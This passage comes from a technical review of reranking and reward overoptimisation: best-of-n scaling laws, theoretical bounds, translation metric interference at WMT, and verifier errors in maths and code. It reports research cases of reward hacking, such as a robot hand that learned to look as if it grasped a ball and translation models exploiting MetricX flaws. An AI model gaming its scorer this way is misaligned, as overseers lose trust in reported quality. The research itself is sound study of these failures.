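Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, find a similar contrast between weak and strong optimisation in a model of an agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective. A sufficiently capable agent does worse than one acting without any knowledge, unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. They also prove that pursuing an objective with very little of this information can be better than acting without knowledge, if a KL penalty keeps optimisation weak enough. Their result about harm assumes an agent that can find the best of all its available plans, a far wider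 search than choosing from a few hundred samples.

The amount of training data also limits how much selection is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model true quality as normal with standard deviation σ and prove that the expected gain is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. If 2pM is 200, the limit stops rising at about 5.3 nats, which corresponds to roughly 550 candidates. The model treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so a scorer can learn nothing about responses outside its training data. Real reward models generalise to new responses, so the bound is more useful for estimating how the limit grows with more data than for choosing the number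 of candidates.

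## How far can one select before true quality falls?

Finding the point where true quality starts to fall requires measuring small differences in average quality at many list lengths. This takes more human ratings than most researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of people. They treated its scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models to predict them, and measured how the large model's scores changed as they selected harder with the smaller models. On average, these "gold" scores rose, levelled off and then fell, following a simple formula.

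### A reward model as the judge

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had originally trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT. The experiment had four steps:

1. A GPT-3 generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. In each of 100,000 pairs, the answer with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one.
3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The other 10,000 served as test data.
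4. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the winner's gold score.

They could use one large sample of answers to estimate the result for any smaller n by averaging the selected answer's gold score over all possible subsets of n answers. They shifted the gold scores so that the generator's average was 0 and scaled them so that one unit was one standard deviation.

### The curve and its peak

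The formula uses d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the average gold score is

R(d) = d(a − bd)

The coefficient a is the initial slope of the gold score, which at first rises almost in proportion to d. The coefficient b controls how quickly the losses from overoptimisation grow. The gold score peaks where its derivative, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/2b, where the score is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at the peak.) The gold score returns to its starting level at d = a/b, twice as far out as the peak.

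As an invented example, suppose a = 0.6 and b = 0.15. The KL formula for best-of-n then gives these results:

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.40 |

The peak is at d = 0.6/0.3 = 2, or 4 nats, which takes 147 candidates. The curve is nearly flat around the peak, and any list of between 17 and about 2,700 candidates gets at least 90 per cent of the maximum gain. A developer who stopped at 17 would lose about a tenth of that gain but generate almost 90 per cent fewer candidates than at the peak.

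The number of candidates at which true quality peaks is extremely sensitive to b. If b were half as large, the peak would be twice as high, at 1.2, but reaching it would take 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates. With a scorer that good, a developer would see gains shrink as the list grew, but would never reach the point where true quality falls.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using lists of up to 1,000 candidates (about 6 nats). It then accurately predicted results for lists of up to 60,000 (about 10 nats), which is better evidence than a close fit to data they had already seen. But they based the formula on measurements rather than deriving it from a theory. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite sample of candidates can guarantee how a scorer will behave on longer lists, so this test does not rule out a different pattern beyond 60,000.

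### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. As the number of parameters increased, a and b changed roughly in proportion to its logarithm, with b getting smaller. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in b as better robustness to unusual, high-scoring answers. They attribute losses from ordinary noise to a.

More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but a and b followed a less clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Repeating the same data did not help. Four passes through those 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, whereas one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and clearly better gold scores. There was weak evidence that reward models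 with the same test loss withstand selection equally well, whether they reached it through larger size or more data.

Gao and colleagues compared generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger generator wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from selection. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, even though a larger generator might be expected to find the reward model's weaknesses sooner. This suggests that the peak depends mainly on the scorer, although the evidence comes from only two generators in one family.

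### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also used the proxy reward models to retrain the generator by reinforcement learning. The gold score then followed a different formula, with its own values of a and b:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

True quality peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Since log d grows much more slowly than d, quality falls later and more gradually.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Each update builds on the changes made by earlier ones, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Best-of-n always samples from the original generator, and its divergence grows only with log n. A generator can also change in ways that add to the divergence without affecting quality. A limit of 10 nats therefore has quite different effects on the two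 methods, and KL divergence is a poor way to compare them.

The proxy score is a better measure for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that human raters judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality when their average proxy scores were the same, although reinforcement learning had moved the generator further from its starting point.

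Gao and colleagues found that penalising KL divergence during retraining did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

The two methods may also need different scorers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

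### How much selection can the training data support?

Aouad and colleagues worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, for which the earlier study gave no formula. Their upper bound from the previous section is σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}). They derive one limit from the KL divergence K and another from the number of comparisons M.

The limit from K starts with a system that chooses without any information about quality. The true quality X of its choice is then normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and for any positive number t

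E[exp(t(X − μ))] = exp(t²σ²/2)

Now suppose the system selects with a scorer and moves the distribution of its choices by at most K nats. A standard inequality states that the new average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f). With f = t(X − μ), this becomes

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

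The limit from M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If a share p of all responses could answer a given prompt, then on average no more than 2pM of the compared responses could answer the current one. In this model the comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the amount by which the best of the compared responses beats the mean, or zero if none does. Since exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(X − μ)) over these responses,

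E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2)

The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so t × E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so choosing the best t in the same way gives E[Z] ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the overall bound.

Aouad and colleagues also describe a data set that comes close to the bound. It contains comparisons between every pair of about √(2M) responses, which reveal their complete order. The gain is then close to σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when K and the amount of data are large. Because log √M is half of log M, the upper bound exceeds this gain by a factor of at most about √2.

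For best-of-n, K is approximately log n − 1. Under the upper bound, extra candidates stop being useful by n ≈ 5pM at the latest. With the constructed data set, they stop being useful at n ≈ 4p√M. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons would therefore multiply the useful number of candidates by between 10 and 100. The theory does not give the number itself, because p is an idealisation that nobody has measured for a real data set, and real comparisons are arranged differently.

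The gain grows far more slowly. A hundredfold increase in 2pM, from 200 to 20,000, raises the upper bound only from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations.

The bound levels off but doesn't fall. In the constructed example, the scorer rates each response at its expected true quality, given all the comparisons. The average true quality of the chosen responses then equals their average proxy score, so selecting harder can't reduce it. True quality can fall only if the scorer uses its data less well, as real networks evidently do.

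Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a Qwen3 generator and found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any list length up to that limit. They then checked how well four formulas described the growth of this peak with M. For the smallest reward model, the fits had these R² values, where 1 is a perfect fit:

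| Peak gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The returns to more data clearly diminish, but the exact formula is less certain. Over this range, √(log M) and log M are almost linearly related, so both fit the data about equally well. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger reward models, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest one when the researchers added noise to its labels.

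The larger training sets also covered more prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons. Some of the improvement may have come from this greater variety, so a developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

The pattern also held when noise reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels, although the fit was looser. It appeared again when an idealised form of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n. This method gives each sampled response a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score. Gold scores for the four prompts examined were not normally distributed, so the formula seems to hold despite some departure from the theory's assumptions.

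### What happens with human raters?

Stiennon and colleagues had already tested harder selection with human raters in 2020. A 1.3-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and the researchers chose from up to 2,048 candidates using either one of three reward models or ROUGE, which measures word overlap. Raters then compared the chosen summaries with the posters' own. When the researchers selected with ROUGE, the raters' preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and it fell much faster with further selection.

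The reward models' weaknesses were much clearer under reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an earlier reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties. Raters liked the summaries more at first, but less with further training, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. One of these summarisers had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the original generator. Best-of-2,048 reaches only 6.6 nats, and best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ candidates to reach 250. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, but a difference this large suggests that reranking never selected as hard.

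The training data may also have protected the reward models. Stiennon and colleagues gradually added comparisons of summaries that earlier reward models had selected, including winners from lists of up to 512, so later reward models could learn from some of the earlier ones' mistakes. In contrast, the proxies in the gold-model experiments learned only from unselected answers.

A larger reward model did not fix all of the remaining faults. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original summary higher only 34 per cent of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 75 per cent of the time. But the smaller model scored a post's title higher than the same title repeated twice 85 per cent of the time, while the larger one did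 so only 58 per cent of the time.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tested best-of-n on a model that searched the web to answer questions. People preferred its best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68 per cent of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers to the original model's single answers only 58 per cent of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-n alone. The researchers suggest that best-of-n benefited from letting the model visit more websites before the reward model chose an answer. They also note that the reward model was trained mainly on ordinary and best-of-n answers, which may have made it more robust to reranking than to reinforcement learning.

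Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) later found the opposite order in *AlpacaFarm*. They trained reward models on human comparisons and asked people to compare each system's answers with those of OpenAI's Davinci003 model. The original generator won 44 per cent of comparisons, best-of-1,024 won 51 per cent and reinforcement learning won 55 per cent. The tasks, list lengths and training settings differed from WebGPT's, so neither method is better in general.

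### Can a gold model stand in for people?

Nakano and colleagues checked this directly in the WebGPT experiments. They trained a second reward model on separate human comparisons and used it to predict how often people would prefer best-of-n answers. It predicted well for n up to 64, and the researchers then used it in place of people to study the effects of model size and data. They did not rely on it for generators retrained by reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 64 answers shifts the output distribution only 3.2 nats from the original generator's, so this check covers a small part of the range that the gold-model studies explored.

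*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that gold models are more consistent than people. Raters employed by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on the same pair of summaries only about 70 per cent of the time, whereas a gold model always gives the same answer. This difference can affect whether a study reproduces the overoptimisation seen with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 65 per cent of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (66 per cent). Yet using GPT-4 as the only judge gave qualitatively different results for overoptimisation. To reproduce what they saw with human feedback, they combined 13 simulated judges and reversed a quarter of the training labels at random. A model that often agrees with people is therefore not necessarily a good substitute for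 them.

A gold model may also share biases with the proxies. If both overrate the same kind of bad answer, the gold score won't show the harm. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used Qwen3 models for both and warns that some of the measured advantage could reflect this common origin instead of human preferences. The same concern applies to Gao and colleagues, who used GPT-3 models for both. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen3 family, but they left human preferences to future work.

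Gold-model experiments measure how well a scorer reproduces its labeller's judgements under strong selection. They don't measure how far those judgements differ from what people really want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. With real users, both errors occur, so true quality could peak earlier than the gold score.

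One of their examples contains such an error. Given the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and 10 candidates, the reranker chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it chose a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it chose a statement that a pothole is a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. That answer's gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

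## Do people agree with the reranker's choices in translation?

Professional raters have checked rerankers' choices most directly in translation. In the early 2020s, raters preferred those choices to ordinary output. In a detailed 2024 study they generally did not, unless the reranker combined several metrics. Automatic scores rose in both periods, so no one could have detected the change from those scores alone.

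### Two ways to choose

*QE reranking* is best-of-n with a quality estimation model as the scorer. *Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding compares the candidates with one another. It uses a metric f(h, y) that measures how well a translation h matches a reference y. Since no human reference exists in real use, other samples from the generator take its place. *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) writes the rule as

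h* = argmax_h (1/|Y|) Σ_y f(h, y)

where h runs over the candidates and y over the set Y of stand-in references, or *pseudo-references*. Usually the same samples serve as both. The name comes from decision theory: if the samples represent the translations that might be right, this choice has the lowest expected loss.

Suppose candidates A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.3. A's average similarity to the other two is 0.70, compared with 0.55 for B and 0.45 for C, so MBR returns A. This rule avoids oddities that occur in only one sample, but it favours a mistake that most of the samples share.

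MBR also takes more computation. With 128 candidates, QE reranking computes 128 scores, while MBR makes 16,384 comparisons. For this reason, *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) uses QE reranking for whole documents, noting that earlier work had not shown MBR to be clearly better.

The metric can be *lexical* or *neural*. Lexical metrics count shared words, as BLEU does, or shared character sequences, as chrF does. Neural metrics such as COMET, MetricX and BLEURT are networks trained to predict human ratings. An MBR system with a neural metric is therefore a reranker with a separately trained scorer, and it can select translations that the scorer rates too highly.

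### Raters turn against single metrics

Early human evaluations favoured reranking. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), professional translators rated MBR choices made with BLEURT above beam search output. Studies in 2022 and 2023 also found that people preferred MBR or QE choices to ordinary output.

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) repeated the comparison with a stronger generator, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They drew 128 translations of each text and chose among them with 17 metrics, one at a time and in combination. The baseline was greedy search. The table gives automatic scores for some of the methods, averaged over 14 language pairs. MetricX predicts the amount of error, so lower is better.

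| Translation chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX (MBR) | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL (MBR) | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL (QE) | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 51.7 | 19.9 |
| chrF (MBR) | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 58.6 | 25.8 |

Each method did best on its own metric. Choosing by one of the three neural metrics also improved the scores on the other two, but it sharply lowered chrF and BLEU. A developer with only these figures could conclude either that the translations had improved in ways that lexical metrics don't measure, or that the neural metrics had the same faults.

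Kovacs and colleagues had raters mark the errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English. Each error added points according to its type and severity, for a total between 0 and 25. The same rater scored every translation of a segment, so a strict rater could not put one system at a disadvantage.

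People did not generally rate translations chosen by a single metric above those from greedy search. In four cases they rated them significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese–English and MetricX's QE version for English–Malayalam, even though other neural metrics had scored these translations as significantly better than the greedy ones.

One Chinese example shows how this can happen. A customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the next sentence reports the seller's reply that it hasn't but could go out in the afternoon. Greedy search translated this correctly, if a little awkwardly. MBR with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet. The rater gave that translation 11 points of error, 10 of them for accuracy, and gave the greedy version 1 point. Even with a human reference, both metrics rated the false translation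 above the greedy one, while CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 preferred the greedy one.

### An ensemble of metrics

The differences between metrics suggest a remedy. In the ensembles that Kovacs and colleagues tested with raters, the simplest rule worked as follows:

1. Each metric ranks the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127.
2. The system averages each candidate's ranks.
3. It returns the candidate with the lowest average.

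Suppose one candidate has ranks of 0, 0, 60 and 80 under four metrics, and another has ranks of 8, 10, 12 and 15. The second wins because its average rank is lower, about 11 compared with 35, even though the first ranks top under two metrics. To win, a candidate that exploits a flaw in one metric also needs good ranks under the others.

Human raters scored the best ensemble significantly higher than greedy search (p < 0.001), and it had the best result for five of the six language pairs. It combined the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, which excluded XCOMET and CometKiwi but included BLEU and other lexical metrics. In the shipping example, it chose a translation with two points of fluency errors and no false statement about stock.

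Ensembles also did better on metrics they did not contain. When Kovacs and colleagues left all lexical metrics out of an ensemble, its choices still scored higher on those metrics than the choices of any single neural metric. They think that each metric overrates some bad translations, but not the same ones, so combining them cancels part of the error. (The same idea applies to reward models.)

An ensemble needs more computation, but a two-stage version can use less computation than ordinary MBR. QE metrics first reduce the 128 candidates to, say, 32, and MBR then chooses among those.

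### Why the verdict changed

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that reranking had less room to improve Gemini's fluency, so the harm from the metric's mistakes could outweigh the benefit. Older translation systems often wrote clumsy sentences, and reranking could improve their output by choosing more fluent ones. Gemini's greedy output was already fluent. Raters scored it above the professional reference translations for all six language pairs, whereas the references had scored higher in the earlier studies.

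The error counts partly support this. For Chinese–English user reviews, choosing translations by MetricX score reduced fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. Accuracy got worse in most language pairs, but for English–German user reviews, the same method cut accuracy errors from 2.32 to 0.89.

MBR has a particular weakness here because a metric such as MetricX, in the version used for MBR, compares a candidate only with the pseudo-references, not with the source text. If many samples contain the same fluent but invented content, a candidate that shares it will match them well.

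Kovacs and colleagues also considered two other explanations. Some of the test data came from speech transcripts and social media posts, which were rare in the metrics' training data, but the kind of text had no clear effect on the results. They may also have tested the wrong metrics, so they measured how well other metrics' scores correlated with the raters' scores. For English–German, no single metric had a correlation above 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement, so switching metrics would probably not have helped much. This check covered only translations that some method had already selected, which are a biased sample of the 128.

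The change of generator may explain the difference, but the study did not test this by running the same metrics and raters on an older system. It also used only one rater per translation and only one generator.

### A second metric is not an independent judge

Grading a reranker with a different metric from the one it used to choose outputs is the usual precaution, but the human ratings show that this is not enough. Translations chosen with MetricX's QE version scored higher than greedy search on six other neural metrics, but human raters scored them lower.

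The second metric can share the first one's errors, just as a gold reward model can share its proxies' biases. Suppose the score used for choosing is the sum of true quality, an error that both metrics share, and an error of its own. The grading metric has the same first two parts and a separate error of its own. If all these parts are independent and normal with a variance of 1, choosing the best of 128 candidates has these average effects:

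| Measure | Gain |
|---|---|
| Score used for choosing | 4.5 |
| Second metric, with a shared error | 3.0 |
| True quality | 1.5 |

The selecting score has a variance of 3. True quality accounts for a third of it, and true quality and the shared error together account for two thirds, so the second metric shows twice the real improvement. A metric whose errors were unrelated to the first one's would show the correct gain of 1.5 on average. A metric with a different name or developer may still share the first one's errors, because neural translation metrics often use similar networks and are trained on similar human ratings.

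Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call it *metric interference* when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. Interference is direct when developers use the metric to choose the final translation, and indirect when they use it in training the generator, for example to select the training data. In the paper's experiments, direct interference distorted the scores more.

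Pombal and colleagues ran MBR over 20 candidates from the 7-billion-parameter translation model Tower-v2. For English–Chinese, choosing by COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. To see whether such a disagreement is normal, they compared it with an improvement that involved no metric, the switch from the 7-billion-parameter model to one with 70 billion. After that switch, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70 per cent of the translations. With MBR, the figure was about 63 per cent, and most of the new disagreements favoured COMET. Translations whose chrF score had not changed gained almost 2 COMET points on average. If COMET had not also been used to choose the translations, a difference of that size between two systems would mean that people preferred the higher-scoring one about 95 per cent of the time.

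Choosing by BLEURT distorted COMET scores in a similar way, though less strongly. In a separate test on human-rated translations, COMET gains from MBR also came with smaller improvements in human ratings than COMET gains from other sources. Language model judges had the same problem. When one such judge, Prometheus 2, chose the Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

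Lexical metrics are not a neutral alternative. Pombal and colleagues point out that they may be biased against translations chosen by a neural metric.

### Correcting the score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which requires no human ratings:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use metrics to choose its output.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
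3. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
4. For the reranked system, replace the real COMET score with the predicted one.

The regression model learns to predict the COMET score that normally goes with a given set of scores on other metrics. If MBR has inflated COMET much more than the other metrics, the prediction will be lower than the actual COMET score. The correction is only partial, because choosing by COMET also inflates related metrics.

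The test used 11 language pairs from WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual translation competition. One entrant used MBR with COMET and came first for every pair by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely each method reproduced the raters' comparisons between this system and the others, including how certain each comparison was. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

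| Method | All comparisons | Strongest systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction made almost no difference overall and only a small difference among the strongest systems. Switching to another neural metric gave slightly worse results than keeping COMET, the metric used to make the choices. Other versions of MintAdjust did better, and the best of 18 reached 0.866 over all comparisons. But because this was the highest of 18 results on one test set, it probably overstates how well that version would do on new data.

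### Choosing from 1,024 translations

Tan and colleagues found a large improvement in human ratings when a single metric chose from 1,024 candidates, although longer lists might be expected to do more harm if single metrics often choose badly from 128. Four bilingual annotators rated English–Japanese translations of 50 segments from 0 to 100, comparing a single sample with the candidate that the QE model CometKiwi-22 scored highest. The human reference translations scored 73.5.

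| Qwen2.5 generator | 1 candidate | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 result, because the baselines differ. The single candidate was a random sample at temperature 1, which is often worse than greedy search output, so some of the gain may come just from avoiding bad samples. As with the automatic scores, the larger generators gained less. With only 50 segments, the smaller differences are uncertain. The 7-billion-parameter model's single translations even scored slightly below the 3-billion model's.

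The annotators rated no translations chosen from pools of between 1 and 1,024 candidates, so quality could have peaked before 1,024. BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. But this is weak evidence that quality fell, because lexical metrics may underrate translations chosen by a neural reranker.

The results for English–Icelandic look much more like overoptimisation. As the list grew, the scores of every neural metric rose steadily, while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for all but the largest generator. Tan and colleagues found that the chosen translations often switched into unrelated languages such as Chinese. Even neural metrics that compare the output with a human reference failed to detect this. There were no human ratings for Icelandic, but text that changes language midway is clearly a bad translation. Reranking therefore won't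 necessarily help a weak generator, because a weak generator produces more bad candidates, including kinds that the scorer cannot recognise.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

The 2025 competition, WMT25, allows a broader comparison. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published an automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* before the human ratings were ready. They warned that it might favour systems that used MBR or QE reranking. Their measure, AutoRank, usually combined three neural metrics with two language-model judges, and gave the best system a score of 1. They used this mixture to limit the influence of any single metric, but noted that the neural metrics' scores were highly correlated and that some teams might have optimised their systems with the same kind of language-model judge.

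*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported final results that differed considerably from AutoRank's. AutoRank had put a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first for all but one language pair. Human evaluators put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs, and Shy-hunyuan-MT well below that overall. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it with a neural metric and a language-model judge as reward signals, so this result is not evidence about reranking. *Mending the Holes* (2026) describes how such training can lead a translation model to exploit flaws in MetricX.

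No team entered the same system with and without reranking. The closest comparison is between Command A, a general language model, and CommandA-WMT, a version its developers tuned for translation and combined with MBR. Human scores run from 0 to 100.

| Language pair | AutoRank, Command A | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human, Command A | Human, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
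| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved for all six pairs, but human ratings improved for only four. The tuning may explain some of these changes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of MBR.

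The result for Egyptian Arabic probably reflects a weakness that the metrics share. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and that QE metrics would probably miss this because they usually receive no information about the target language. All three neural metrics scored CommandA-WMT above Command A. The GPT-4.1 judge, whose prompt named the target language, scored CommandA-WMT lower, at 75.4 against 80.0 for Command A, but this gap was far smaller than the one in the raters' scores.

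AutoRank could overrate or underrate a system that used reranking. Algharb used both MBR and QE, and human raters ranked it first for English–Chinese, while AutoRank ranked it fourth among the systems they rated. In2x used MBR and an ensemble, and AutoRank ranked it second for English–Japanese, while human raters ranked it 12th of 18 systems. A system's use of reranking is therefore not enough to predict how far its automatic score will differ from human judgements.

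Individual metrics sometimes disagreed with human raters even more. For English–Czech, Laniqo, a preference-tuned system that used MBR and QE reranking, had the second-highest XCOMET score of all the entries, 0.608 against Gemini's 0.574. Human raters gave Laniqo 66.1 and Gemini 88.7. The GPT-4.1 judge was much closer to the raters, giving them 69.9 and 91.5. Its errors were evidently less like XCOMET's, which made it the better check in this case. That advantage may not last, because Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had already used the same kind of judge, with a different language model, as a training signal.

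## What happens when the scorer judges answers right or wrong?

The answer to a mathematics problem is usually right or wrong, and a program either does what it should or doesn't, whereas translation quality is a matter of degree. This makes a verifier's mistakes easier to count in mathematics and programming. The verifier can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*). False positives do more harm, because a system can make up for a rejected right answer by generating another.

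### Coverage and selection

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage and selection separately on 128 problems from MATH, which is generally harder than GSM8K. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 10,000 solutions to each problem, then tried three ways of choosing: the most common final answer, the solution with the highest reward model score, and a vote weighted by those scores.

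Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raised coverage from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent, but the selection method that improved most raised its accuracy only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. The generator rarely solved the additional problems, so their correct answers couldn't win a majority vote. The reward model could in principle have picked out those answers, but it seldom did.

Brown and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and found it sound in 96. Even on problems where at most 10 per cent of the answers were correct, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 cases, and three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong answer key. At least on these easier problems, then, rare correct answers usually came from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses, so a better scorer than the reward model could have used the reasoning to identify them.

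Coverage also grows more slowly than a generator's average accuracy suggests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, notes that the same Llama model solves the MATH problems 27 per cent of the time on average. Ten attempts would cover 96 per cent of the problems if all were equally hard, but they cover only 61 per cent because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

For programming tasks, automatic tests can select among the outputs. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the SWE-bench software bugs, Brown and colleagues raised the share of bugs fixed by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. They counted a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the project's tests, so the result depends on those tests, in which they found two kinds of fault.

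In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 per cent of the problems had *flaky* tests, which gave different results when run repeatedly on the same program. Some occasionally failed the reference solution, and others occasionally passed a faulty program. Repeated sampling makes a false pass more likely. If a test passes a faulty fix on 2 per cent of runs, at least one of 250 such fixes will pass 99 per cent of the time. Leaving out the affected problems gave similar results, so the flaky tests had little effect in this case.

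The tests in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, produced false negatives. For 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct. Some problems allowed several correct outputs, but the tests accepted only one. Other tests used invalid inputs, such as zero where the problem description specified a positive number.

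### Early verifiers for school mathematics

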